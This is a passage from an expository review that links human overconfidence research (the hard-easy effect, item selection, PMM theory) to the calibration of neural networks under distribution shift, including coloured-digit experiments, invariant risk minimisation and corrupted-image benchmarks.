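Juslin and colleagues agreed that the hard-easy effect is common but doubted that it reveals much about how people think. They described three artefacts that can produce the effect in people whose underlying judgments are unbiased, generally with the crossover from overconfidence to underconfidence near 75%.

The scale-end effect comes from errors in reporting confidence. Suppose people's reports stray from their real confidence by 10 points, equally often up and down, on a scale from 50% to 100%. Someone who is guessing has a real confidence of 50%. An upward error gives a report of 60%, but a downward error cannot go below 50%, so the average report is 55% and the person looks overconfident by 5 points. Someone who knows every answer reports 100% or 90%, averages 95%, and looks underconfident by 5 points. For someone whose real confidence is 75%, the errors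 cancel out and the average report is still 75%.

Linear dependency arises because accuracy is part of the overconfidence score. Juslin and colleagues imagine four judges who all have a true accuracy of 75% and a mean confidence of 75%. Suppose each answers 20 questions, and two are lucky and get 16 right while the other two get 14. The lucky judges have a measured accuracy of 80% and look underconfident by 5 points, while the unlucky ones have a measured accuracy of 70% and look overconfident by 5. The correlation between accuracy and overconfidence is −1, although the four judges are identical and none is biased.

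Luck of this kind affects accuracy much more than confidence. A person may apply the same cue to many questions. If a test happens to include unusually many questions on which the cue fails, the person's accuracy will drop but their confidence will stay the same.

When two quantities are imperfectly correlated, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other, which is called regression to the mean. Suppose people answer questions on ten topics and get 60% right on each of five hard topics and 90% right on each of five easy ones. They are 60% confident on four of the hard topics and 90% confident on the fifth, and they are 90% confident on four of the easy topics and 60% confident on the fifth. Their confidence and accuracy both average 75% across the ten topics. But their mean confidence is 66% on the hard topics, so they are overconfident there by 6 points, and 84% on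 the easy topics, so they are underconfident there by 6 points.

Sorting the same ten topics by confidence reverses the pattern, so a researcher could report either one from the same answers. People got 84% right where they were 90% confident and 66% right where they were 60% confident, which makes them look overconfident when they feel sure and underconfident when they feel unsure.

Some of this regression comes from measurement error that would not recur in a second test. People may also consistently misjudge certain topics. Juslin and colleagues accept that this would be a more genuine hard-easy effect, but they doubt that it reflects a bias in how people process information. If people are overconfident because they search their memory for supporting evidence, it is hard to see why they would start searching for opposing evidence once a task is easy enough for them to get more than 75%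 right. Gigerenzer later described mistaking random error for systematic error as one form of the "bias bias", his term for the tendency to see biases where there are none.

Juslin and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test, under which overconfidence is clear evidence of a bias only if it appears at most levels of difficulty, including above 75% accuracy, where the artefacts push towards underconfidence. They found no study with a representative sample, accuracy above 75% and significant overconfidence. Accuracy on Griffin and Tversky's three topics (the populations, voting rates and education levels of American states) was 68%, 51% and 49%. A person who is right half the time cannot score as underconfident on a scale that starts at 50%, so two of the three topics could hardly have shown anything but overconfidence.

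The stricter test works well against the claim that people are overconfident in general. It is less fair to Griffin and Tversky, whose theory predicts underconfidence when people have a lot of good evidence. A real bias that depended on the quality of the evidence would still fail the test.

### Selected and representative samples

To find out whether how questions are selected matters apart from their difficulty, Juslin and colleagues collected the data available to them in June 1998. They included only general-knowledge tests with two possible answers and a confidence scale from 50% to 100%, and left out data from experiments in which some manipulation had changed the results. They classified a sample as representative only if the original researchers stated that they had defined an environment, such as all the countries of the world, and drawn questions from it at random. They classified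 all other samples as selected.

| | 95 selected samples | 35 representative samples |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Correct | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence score | 9 points | 1 point |
| Average size of the score, ignoring its sign | 10 points | 3 points |

Mean confidence was the same in both groups, and the difference in overconfidence came almost entirely from accuracy, as the item-selection account predicts. The last row shows that the low average for representative samples is not just the result of large positive and negative scores cancelling out.

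Griffin and Tversky's objection still applies to these averages, since the selected samples were harder. Juslin and colleagues therefore took the 12 representative samples with accuracy below 70% and matched them with the 29 selected samples that had the same accuracy to two decimal places. Mean accuracy was 65% in both groups. The overconfidence score was 10 points for the selected samples and 5 for the representative ones, each with a margin of error of 2 points.

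These figures imply that people were about 75% confident on the hard selected samples and 70% confident on the equally hard representative ones. They seem to have noticed more of the difficulty when it was normal for the topic than when it came from the choice of questions. Because the two groups of samples were equally hard, difficulty alone cannot explain the gap between them, so Griffin and Tversky's objection is not a complete explanation. But people were still overconfident on the hard representative samples, which PMM theory does not predict for a familiar environment.

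Matching can introduce regression effects, because a representative sample with 65% accuracy may have scored low partly by chance. That would raise its overconfidence score and shrink the difference between the groups, so the true effect of selection may be larger than 5 points. Loose classification would also shrink the difference, since some of the "selected" samples may have been close to random.

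However, 17 of the 35 representative samples came from the reviewers' own laboratory in Uppsala, where they had developed a theory much like that of Gigerenzer and his co-authors. To check whether nationality could explain the result, they compared selected and representative samples separately for Swedish participants and for the others, who were mainly American, and found a significant difference in both groups. The studies also differed in many other ways, and the reviewers advise caution about cause and effect.

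### What remains of the slope

The hard-easy effect persisted in representative samples. Across all 35, the slope of overconfidence against accuracy was −0.53. For each 10-point drop in accuracy, confidence fell by only 4.7 points, so overconfidence rose by 5.3. The slope for selected samples was steeper, at −0.72.

Juslin and colleagues then tried to remove two of the artefacts from the 17 data sets for which they had the original answers. For the scale-end effect, they fitted a model in which each person has an accurate sense of how likely an answer is to be right but reports it with a random error. Reports that would fall outside the scale are recorded as 50% or 100%. The model fitted the calibration curve closely when the random error had a standard deviation of about 14 points (a variance of 0.02). With this much error, perfectly calibrated people would appear overconfident by 6 points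 at 50% accuracy and underconfident by 6 points at 100%. A straight line between these two values gives 2 to 3 points of overconfidence at 65% accuracy, about half of the overconfidence on the hard representative samples.

To correct for linear dependency, they used a split-half method introduced by Klayman and three colleagues in 1999. They divided the questions and answers in each data set into two halves, measured accuracy in one half and overconfidence in the other, and then swapped the halves. A judge with a true accuracy of 75% may get 80% right in one half by luck but will still get 75% right on average in the other, so the luck that raises measured accuracy does not also lower measured overconfidence.

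| Representative samples from Uppsala | Slope | Share of variance explained by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | −0.63 | 51% |
| Corrected for scale-end effects | −0.41 | 31% |
| Corrected for linear dependency | −0.42 | 23% |
| Corrected for both | −0.20 | 6% |

After both corrections, the predicted score was 3 points of overconfidence at 50% accuracy and 6 points of underconfidence at 100%. Klayman and his colleagues had also found no significant hard-easy effect across eight topics after splitting their data.

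Each of these corrections alone cut the slope by about a third, and together they show that ordinary noise can produce much of the hard-easy effect. They do not show that the remaining effect is zero, because the 95% confidence interval for the final slope runs from −0.47 to +0.07. Confidence might therefore fall by about 5 to 11 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy. Even this interval may be too narrow, because swapping the halves turned 17 data sets into 34 points that are not independent.

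Both corrections may also remove too much. Half a test gives a noisier measure of accuracy than a whole one, and noise in the horizontal-axis variable flattens any slope. The scale-end correction assumes that people's internal sense of probability is accurate and treats all the flattening of the calibration curve as reporting error. If some people do respond too weakly to difficulty, the model will count part of that bias as error. Juslin and colleagues warn that such mistakes can add up when researchers combine corrections.

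The review also does not cover other kinds of question, such as those that ask for a range that should contain the population of a country. People show more overconfidence on these. In 1999, Juslin and two colleagues traced most of this difference to how random error interacts with the format, but they also found a modest bias towards staying too close to one's first guess.

### Why almost every judge shows the effect

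Nine years after the review, Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, proved that the effect is nearly unavoidable. He defined it as a negative covariance between accuracy and overconfidence across tests. Since overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy,

cov(accuracy, overconfidence) = cov(accuracy, confidence) − var(accuracy)

The right-hand side is negative exactly when

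r × sd(confidence) < sd(accuracy)

where r is the correlation between mean confidence and accuracy across tests, and sd is the standard deviation. Because r cannot exceed 1, the effect must appear whenever confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does.

The data of Juslin and colleagues easily meet this condition. The standard deviation of mean confidence was 4 points in both groups of samples, while that of accuracy was 8 points in the selected samples and 7 in the representative ones. Both groups were therefore bound to show a hard-easy effect, regardless of how participants arrived at their confidence judgments.

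In one of Merkle's examples, a student rushes through a 45-minute experiment in three minutes. The student's confidence is unrelated to the questions, so r is zero and the effect appears. The effect also appears for a judge who knows the exact probability of being right on every question, because luck still makes the number of correct answers vary from test to test. For judges between these extremes, Merkle used the same kind of reporting-error model as Juslin and colleagues. If people's real confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the variance of the reporting error would have to reach 0.167 before the effect could disappear, but estimates from real data are between 0.015 and 0.03. He found exceptions only for tests on which people are nearly certain of every answer.

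The proof also makes the reversals that Gigerenzer and his co-authors cited from two earlier studies less impressive. Two tests can easily depart from a trend that is clear across twenty, so these cases do not refute the hard-easy effect and are weak evidence for PMM theory.

Merkle concluded that the effect is no evidence of how good a judge is, which is true of its presence but not always of its size. Suppose a perfectly calibrated judge's confidence is spread over the whole scale, and the judge's true accuracy varies between tests with a standard deviation of 7 points. Luck alone gives a slope of about −0.4 with 50 questions per test, but only about −0.003 with 10,000. The student who ignores the questions has a slope of about −1 however long the tests are. A steep slope on very long tests therefore cannot come from luck in measured accuracy.

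The hard-easy effect could come from insensitivity to difficulty, but this phrase can be misleading as an explanation. Merkle notes that the condition that mean confidence has a smaller standard deviation than accuracy is itself a definition of insensitivity. Saying that people show the effect because they are insensitive in this sense just describes the data again. An explanation has to include a reason why confidence responds weakly to difficulty, as Griffin and Tversky's theory does.

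### Questions that mislead without warning

The item-selection account requires that people fail to notice when a question is misleading. Koriat (2017) tested this in *Can People Identify “Deceptive” or “Misleading” Items*. He showed 20 students pairs of drawings and asked which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. In an earlier experiment, most people had chosen wrongly on 8 of the 40 pairs of lines and 15 of the 40 pairs of shapes. Koriat warned the students that some pairs were deceptive and asked them to pick these out. They called 53% of the misleading pairs deceptive and 51% of the others.

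Students also failed with general-knowledge questions unless Koriat told them the correct answers. He argues that wrong answers to such questions come from the same process that usually produces right ones, so nothing about them feels unusual. For example, using the soccer-team cue feels the same whether it works or fails for a given pair of cities. His results suggest that people do better on problems where a quick intuition is wrong but careful reasoning would correct it.

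On misleading questions, people are more confident in the wrong answer than in the right one. Having many such questions in a test lowers AUROC as well as calibration, because right answers no longer get higher confidence than wrong ones.

Koriat reviewed earlier work and found that random samples of questions had produced little evidence of overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues had already counted most of the studies he cites for this, so those studies add little independent support. In one of them, published in 1994, Juslin asked "selectors" other than the experimenter to choose questions that would test someone's knowledge. Participants were strongly overconfident on the selected questions but not on a random sample. The selectors had no reason to favour either theory, and trying to create a good test was enough to produce overconfidence.

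### What to look for in a machine

Selection and weak sensitivity to difficulty both produce overconfidence on hard questions, but their effects on other questions differ. Suppose a model is 75% accurate and 75% confident on an ordinary random sample. Someone then selects questions on which its usual cues fail, so that its accuracy drops to 55%, and also draws a random sample from an easier topic, on which the model is 95% accurate. The table compares a model that has learned how reliable its cues are with one whose confidence changes only half as much as its accuracy.

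| Test questions | Accuracy | Confidence with well-learned cues | Confidence with weak sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked because the cues fail | 55% | 75% | 65% |
| Ordinary random sample | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Easy random sample | 95% | 95% | 85% |

Accuracy falls under selection while confidence stays the same, whereas under weak sensitivity confidence also falls, but by too little, and overconfidence turns into underconfidence on the easy questions. A hard test alone may not distinguish the two, because a model whose confidence did not vary with difficulty at all would also stay at 75% on the selected questions. The easy sample would reveal this lack of sensitivity, because the model's confidence would still be 75%.

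Researchers can also repeat the matched comparison of Juslin and colleagues with a model, using two sets of questions that it answers equally accurately, only one of which was chosen for being misleading. If only difficulty matters, the model should be equally overconfident on both. Models can answer thousands of questions, so chance variation in measured accuracy would have very little effect on the result.

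## Digit classifiers tested where their training cues no longer hold

In PMM theory's terms, a neural network's training data are the reference class, features such as colour and outline are the cues, and the network's confidence should match how often those features accompanied the right label in training.

Gigerenzer and colleagues had to assume that people's estimates of cue validity are about right. In a network, the training objective makes these estimates match the training data, at least in the simplest case. If colour is the only feature available and 85% of red digits are labelled "high", the network minimises its average negative log-likelihood by giving "high" a probability of 85% for every red digit.

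PMM theory does not map exactly onto neural networks. In the theory, a person stops at the first cue that separates the two objects, whereas a network combines evidence from many features at once. Networks also do not always favour the most valid cue. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine a network that learns from photographs of cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, then fails on cows on a beach. They suggest that training favours simple solutions, and that a large green area is easier to detect than an animal's shape.

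Networks can also memorise the exceptions to a cue. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes networks that relied almost exclusively on a simple misleading cue in their training pictures, such as the brightness of the background. They often still classified every exception in the training data correctly because they had overfitted to those pictures, but their accuracy on new exceptions was in several cases below 10%. Under PMM theory, each exception a person meets lowers the validity of the cue. A network that has memorised its exceptions is no longer penalised for them, so its confidence can rise above the cue's validity even in the training environment.

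### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues built their test from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. The network has to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). The researchers first flipped the label of a random 25% of the pictures, so the digit's shape agrees with the final label in 75% of them. They then coloured each digit red or green so that colour agrees with the final label in 90% of one training set and 80% of another, but in only 10% of the test pictures.

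If the two training sets are equally large, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time overall. A network that used colour alone would be 85% confident and 85% correct in training. In the test it would still be 85% confident but only 10% correct, so it would be overconfident by 75 percentage points. PMM theory gives the same figure for a person who stops at the most valid cue.

A network that made the best use of both cues would do slightly better. Shape and colour err independently, so their odds multiply:

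odds for the colour's label, if shape agrees = (0.85 / 0.15) × (0.75 / 0.25) = 17

odds for the colour's label, if shape disagrees = (0.85 / 0.15) ÷ (0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.9

These odds correspond to confidence of 94.4% and 65.4%. Colour was the more reliable cue in training, so the network follows colour in both cases, and it too gets only 10% of the test pictures right.

| Shape and colour | Confidence | Accuracy, 90% training set | Accuracy, 80% training set | Accuracy, test set |
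|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 94.4% | 96.4% | 92.3% | 25.0% |
| Disagree | 65.4% | 75.0% | 57.1% | 3.6% |

Shape and colour disagree in 32.5% of the training pictures and 70% of the test pictures. The network's mean confidence therefore falls from 85% to 74%, but in the test it is still 64 percentage points higher than the network's accuracy.

This network has learned the validity of both cues exactly, and its confidence falls by 11 points because the cues disagree more often. That fall could be mistaken for weak sensitivity to difficulty. The network would also be underconfident if colour became more reliable. With 97% agreement, its confidence would be 87% and its accuracy 97%. A hard-easy pattern can therefore arise in a judge that has learned the cue validities perfectly.

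The test set is a selected sample in the sense of PMM theory. A quiz writer could produce it from pictures like those in the training sets by choosing nine exceptions to the colour cue for every picture that follows it. This selection destroys calibration but does not affect the ranking of answers. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time whether colour is right or wrong, so the AUROC of the ideal combination is 0.75 in both training and test. Temperature scaling cannot restore calibration, because accuracy is 10% and confidence in the chosen one of two classes never drops below 50%.

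### What trained networks did

Arjovsky and colleagues reported the accuracy of networks trained in several ways. The table sets their results beside the calculated values.

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone, or the ideal combination (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Shape alone (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
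| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |

No rule based only on colour and shape can exceed 85% accuracy on the training sets, so the ordinary network must have memorised some pictures. Its test accuracy of 17.1% is what it would get by following shape instead of colour on about one in nine pictures where the two disagree.

Two of the same researchers repeated the experiment in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) and came closer to the calculation. Ordinary networks scored 10.0% on the test set when the researchers chose the training settings using data like the training data, and 30.0% when they used the test environment itself.

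They also changed which two of the three sets were used for training. If a network trains on the sets with 80% and 10% agreement, colour agrees with the label 45% of the time on average and is almost useless. Following shape is then the best strategy and gives 75% accuracy on the remaining set. Ordinary networks scored 72.7%. When they trained on the 90% and 10% sets, where colour is uninformative overall, they scored 73.2%. The networks used whichever cue worked better in their training data rather than always relying on colour.

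These figures are accuracies, but the calculation also predicts confidence. In *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, Yoshida and Naganuma (2024) found that networks given ordinary training on coloured digits had a higher ECE in the test environment than in the training environments. This supports the direction of the prediction, but does not yet confirm its size of 64 to 75 points. Memorisation could make the actual figure higher.

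### Calibration in every environment at once

The network that combines the cues is miscalibrated on each training set even before the test. When it is 65.4% confident, it is right 75.0% of the time in one set and 57.1% in the other. Pooling the two sets cancels these errors, so an overall calibration check would not reveal them.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to use such differences by finding features on which the same classifier is the best one in every training environment. Solving this problem exactly is too difficult, so Arjovsky and colleagues substituted a penalty. The penalty applies if multiplying all the network's logits by a number slightly different from 1 would reduce its error in any of the environments. This multiplication is equivalent to temperature scaling, so the penalty disappears when the best temperature is 1 in every environment, which is a rather coarse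 test of calibration.

The penalty is also unreliable. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that it can fail on a simplified version of the problem with one bit for shape and one for colour. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* reports that networks trained with the penalty scored only 10.1% on the reversed colours when the researchers chose the settings without test data.

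Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, proposed a stricter condition, that the network be calibrated in each environment separately:

P(y = 1 | f(x) = α, environment e) = α

for every value α that the network's output f(x) takes, and every training environment e. In their example, a classifier gives a group of patients a 90% probability of being ill. If 85% of such patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier probably relies on something that differs between the hospitals, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays.

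Under this condition, once a classifier's output is known, knowing which environment a picture came from adds no information about its label. Wald and colleagues define freedom from spurious correlations as this independence of label and environment given the output. They also prove a near-converse. If a classifier's outputs have this independence, recoding them can make the classifier calibrated in every training environment without increasing its squared error in any of them.

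Only two classifiers pass on the two-bit version of the coloured digits. One uses shape alone and assigns 75% confidence to its answer. The other assigns 50% to every input, and only an accuracy requirement rules it out.

Wald and colleagues prove that, in a restricted case, calibration across enough training environments carries over to new ones. They assume that the classifier is linear, that the features follow a normal distribution within each class, and that data are unlimited. Some features have the same distribution given the label in every environment, and others, the unstable features, do not. The training environments must also differ from one another in a sufficiently general way, which excludes only rare coincidences. If a classifier is calibrated in more than twice as many training environments as there are unstable features, it must give every unstable feature a weight of zero.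 It will then be calibrated in every other environment of this kind too. A companion theorem covers regression with features that cause the outcome.

Both theorems assume that there are no hidden variables and that the environment does not act on the label directly. Even one unstable feature would require three training environments. The coloured digits have two, which are enough only because the cues are so simple. A photograph may contain thousands of unstable features, and Wald and colleagues treat the theorems more as motivation than as a justification for using the method on real networks.

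Their experiments give it some practical support. They trained 300 networks on coloured digits, using three methods and many settings. Average ECE in the training environments correlated at −0.92 with accuracy in the test environment, compared with −0.59 for the IRM penalty. They then added a penalty for miscalibration in each training environment and tested it on detecting tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Accuracy at an unseen hospital rose from 66.7% to 75.8%.

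About half of that gain may come simply from moving the cut-off between "tumour" and "no tumour". Recalibrating the finished network on data pooled from all the training hospitals raised accuracy to 71.2%, and this kind of recalibration keeps the order of the outputs, so it can change an answer only by moving the cut-off. Minimising the worst error across hospitals instead of pooling their data also gave 71.2%. These are accuracy results, so they do not show that confidence was right at the new hospital.

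Yoshida and Naganuma point out that a network can be equally miscalibrated in every environment. If it is always overconfident by 10 points, a given confidence level still corresponds to the same accuracy in each. In practice, they found that ECE was similar across environments mostly when it was low. IRM's penalty improved calibration in the test environment on coloured digits, but on three other data sets ECE varied more between environments with the penalty than with ordinary training (an average variance of 31.1 against 13.4). A version that also compressed the network's internal features reduced the average variance to 9.4.

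*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) proves a related result without requiring linear classifiers or normal distributions. If a classifier stays calibrated under every reweighting of the training data that could turn them into the test data, then no recoding of its outputs could reduce its test error by much. Those reweightings are hard to list in advance. Anyone who thought of reweighting the coloured digits by whether colour matches the label would already know not to trust colour.

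### Misleading cues outside the digits

Later work finds confident errors from misleading cues in other settings. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) gives a minimal example in which one feature determines the label and another only tends to go with it. A classifier that learns to use both is confidently wrong about some of the points where they conflict. Methods that ask people to label the examples a model is least certain about therefore miss these points, which would correct the model. In medicine, *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) examines calibration with cues that occur naturally, such as chest drains and differences between X-ray machines. It builds on an earlier finding that a model became more overconfident after training on deliberately biased data than on clean data.

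Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, varied the validity of a cue for language models. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, a university, an employer and three other attributes. A person's surname determined each attribute with probability ρ; otherwise the attribute was random. They trained small language models on texts describing half of these people and tested several ways of detecting made-up answers, including measures based on token probabilities. Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0 but became much worse as ρ rose to 0.9. The researchers also trained models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. The models did so less often when surnames were more informative, and models with a billion parameters were no better at this than models with 100 million.

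Whether this is overconfidence depends on what counts as a correct answer. The researchers counted "I don't know" as the correct answer for anyone absent from the training texts. But at ρ = 0.9, a guess based on the surname would be right at least nine times in ten for new people from the same population, so high confidence in that guess would be well calibrated. The same confidence would be too high only for a sample selected to contain people whose surnames lead to the wrong guess.

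The paper's theoretical analysis supports this reading. Wang, Dong and colleagues study kernel regression, a method that approximates very wide neural networks. In their example, inputs in some regions have the same label 99% of the time, and inputs elsewhere have either label half the time. With enough data, even a model that fits every training example perfectly produces outputs for new inputs that correspond to about 99% confidence in the predictable regions and about 50% elsewhere. These confidence levels match the cue validities, as PMM theory predicts.

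The researchers could not set ρ for existing language models, so they used Wikipedia to measure how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same articles. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 reported higher confidence and repeated the same answer more often when the names were closely associated. The models may also be more accurate on such questions, so this alone does not show miscalibration. The results for two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, are more telling, because most detectors were barely better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones when the names were most closely associated. With the coloured digits, by contrast, the stable shape cue preserved the ranking.

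### Networks that learn to predict their own errors

To explain the positive evidence bias in human perception, Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, trained networks with a second output that predicted the probability that the classification was correct, unlike a softmax output, which is a by-product of learning to classify. People show the bias when they are more confident about a bright digit with a lot of visual noise than about a faint digit with little noise, even though the experimenter has adjusted the images so that accuracy is the same. It is as if they counted the evidence for their answer and neglected the evidence against it.

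The networks showed the same bias, although their training had rewarded accurate confidence. It appeared when they classified handwritten digits and images from CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of object). It also appeared when they judged the tilt of a pattern and could take a small guaranteed reward instead of answering. Webb and colleagues then changed the statistics of the digit images used for training, and trained 100 networks in each condition.

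| What varied in training | Confidence in bright, noisy digits compared with faint, clear ones |
|---|---|
| Contrast and noise, independently | Higher by 0.05 |
| Contrast only | Higher by 0.27 |
| Noise only | Lower |
| Both together, in a fixed ratio | No difference |

If only contrast varies in training, bright digits are the ones the network usually gets right, so brightness is a valid cue to its accuracy. If only noise varies, the valid cue is a clear picture. The experimenter matched the test pictures for accuracy, so neither cue predicts accuracy on them. This is another case of item selection, but here it affects a cue to whether the answer is right instead of a cue to the answer itself.

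To check whether the networks' strategy was a good one, Webb and colleagues compressed the training pictures into two dimensions and used them, rather than the test conditions, to calculate how likely an ideal observer would be to answer correctly at each point. The ideal observer showed the same bias and accounted for 89% of the variation in the networks' confidence, close to the maximum of about 90% that any model could reach. A rule that counts only the evidence for the chosen answer accounted for 82%, and one that weighs the evidence on both sides equally accounted for 42%.

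The experiment is strong evidence that training data can create a confidence bias, remove it or reverse it. It is weaker evidence about overconfidence, because the bias is a difference in confidence between two conditions with the same accuracy. A network could show it while being underconfident in both. The networks also received feedback on whether each training answer was correct, which people rarely get.

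Adding random noise to the first layer of the trained networks lowered accuracy and raised confidence, as magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex had done in an earlier human study. With that layer's activity cut to 1% of normal, the networks could still classify many pictures, but their confidence was low and no longer differed between right and wrong answers. Webb and colleagues compare this to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex say they are guessing but often answer correctly. In these networks at least, confidence seems to rise with the strength of the internal signal, so a change in the input could cause overconfidence or underconfidence depending on how it affects that signal.

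Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming (2026), in *Confidence is detection-like in high-dimensional spaces*, offer another explanation. They call confidence "detection-like" when it depends mainly on how strongly something seems to be present, and much less on how far the evidence favours one answer over another. They show that this is optimal for someone who has more alternatives in mind than the experimenter offers, though it looks irrational if only two answers are possible.

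In their model, an observer receives noisy evidence for each alternative and multiplies it by μ, the observer's sensitivity. The softmax of the results gives the confidence in the chosen alternative. Suppose μ = 1 and the choice is between a 4 and a 6. If the evidence is 2 for the 4 and 0 for the 6, an observer who considers only these two digits is 88% confident in the 4. Raising the evidence to 3 and 1 leaves confidence at 88%, because the difference is the same. If the observer considers all ten digits, with zero evidence for the other eight, the same increase raises confidence from 45% to 65%.

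They measure the bias by comparing how strongly confidence responds to evidence for the chosen answer and to evidence for some rejected alternative i:

bias = log(1 + Σ exp(μ (x(j) − x(i))))

where the sum leaves out a and i. With two alternatives, the sum is empty and the bias is zero. With ten, if all the rejected alternatives have equal evidence, confidence is nine times as sensitive to evidence for the chosen answer as to evidence for any one of the others.

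Kozyra and colleagues retrained Webb's networks on between two and ten digits, and the bias grew with the number of digits, as predicted. Average confidence fell, but accuracy in the test conditions stayed at 55%. The worked example shows why this mechanism poorly explains general overconfidence. If the digit really is a 4 or a 6, the observer who considers all ten digits is right 88% of the time in both cases and is therefore underconfident.

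Their account does explain one finding that Webb's cannot easily explain. In a 2020 experiment by Sepulveda and colleagues, the bias reversed when people had to pick the less valuable of two items instead of the more valuable one. A network whose bias came only from its training data would need retraining to reverse it, while an observer could change which alternatives count. But the number of alternatives cannot fully explain the bias either, because Webb's digit networks chose among ten digits in all four training conditions and their bias still ranged from strongly positive to negative.

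## Image classifiers on corrupted, relocated and unfamiliar pictures

The researchers planted a cue in the coloured digits and knew how often it would fail. An ordinary photograph gives a classifier thousands of cues, and nobody can say in advance which will remain reliable in fog, with a new scanner or at a different hospital. Researchers therefore cannot calculate the overconfidence beforehand, as PMM theory would require, but they can change the pictures step by step and compare how far accuracy and confidence fall.

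### Sixteen distortions at five strengths

Ovadia and colleagues set the pattern for this work in 2019. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested them on distorted copies of new pictures. They made 80 distorted versions of each test set, using 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, fog and pixelation, at five strengths each. This is covariate shift, because the distortions change the pictures but not their correct labels. They ran similar tests on rotated digits, newsgroup messages, and records of online advertisements in which they replaced a growing share of the entries with random ones.

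They mainly wanted to compare ways of estimating confidence. The baseline was the largest softmax probability, uncorrected, and temperature scaling corrected it using undistorted pictures. Dropout classifies each picture many times, with random parts of the network switched off each time, and averages the results. An ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting values. The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE across the distorted versions.

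| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

As the distortion grew stronger, accuracy fell and ECE rose for every method. The methods performed similarly under mild distortion but differed greatly under heavy distortion. On a quarter of the distorted versions of CIFAR-10, even a temperature-scaled network had an ECE of 18% or more.

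Ensembles lower confidence where their members disagree. If two networks give a blurred animal a 90% probability of being a cat and a third gives it 5%, the average is about 62%. Five networks were enough for most of the benefit. Under medium or heavy distortion, a single network with twice as many filters (the pattern detectors of an image network) gave no benefit, so size alone does not explain the improvement.

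The ranking of methods depended partly on the task. On digits, a Bayesian method that learns a range of values for each weight had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test pictures but performed best under strong distortion. The researchers had trouble getting this method to work on larger data sets such as ImageNet. On the advertising records, temperature scaling made calibration slightly worse, with a median ECE of 11.3% compared with 9.7% for no correction.

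### Why a fitted temperature stops working

Suppose a network sorts pictures into two classes, and on familiar pictures the logit of its chosen class always leads the other by 4. Its confidence is then 98%, but its accuracy is only 88%. Temperature scaling fitted on these pictures gives T = 2, which halves the lead and lowers confidence to 88%, matching its accuracy. On foggy pictures, the lead before scaling falls to 3 and accuracy falls to 60%. Dividing by the same T gives a lead of 1.5 and a confidence of 82%, so the network is overconfident by 22 points.

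The right temperature for a set of pictures in this example is

T = lead / log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

which is 2.0 for the clear pictures and 7.4 for the foggy ones. One temperature would suit both only if fog reduced the lead in proportion to the log-odds of being right. Here it cut the lead by a quarter and the log-odds by four-fifths. Fitting the temperature on foggy pictures produces the opposite error. With T = 7.4, confidence on clear pictures drops to 63%, which is 25 points below accuracy.

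### Is this a hard-easy effect?

An image classifier's confidence falls when pictures get harder, but its accuracy can fall further. Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, compared an ImageNet network's mean confidence on familiar photographs and on black-and-white sketches of the same 1,000 kinds of object. Its confidence on the sketches was 64% of its level on the photographs. Because confidence cannot exceed 100%, it was at most 64% on the sketches. Before any correction, the network's confidence on the sketches exceeded its accuracy by 24.6 points, so its accuracy was 39% or lower, compared with 79% on the photographs.

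The network lost about 5 to 9 points of confidence for every 10 points of accuracy it lost, depending on its initial confidence. In the representative samples that Juslin and his co-authors reviewed, people lost 4.7 points. The network was therefore at least as sensitive to difficulty as they were, but it was still badly overconfident because its accuracy fell so far.

A hard-easy effect also includes underconfidence on easy material. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so it cannot show this directly, but comparing two fitted temperatures can. The table gives the average ECE that Zou and colleagues measured for the same network on distorted ImageNet pictures. The last column shows results for an earlier method that fits the temperature to pictures with added random noise.

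| Strength of distortion | No correction | Temperature from clear pictures | Temperature from noisy pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1% | 2.5% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 7.9% | 2.8% | 8.7% |
| 3 | 9.8% | 3.8% | 7.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 5.2% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 15.5% | 7.7% | 4.4% |

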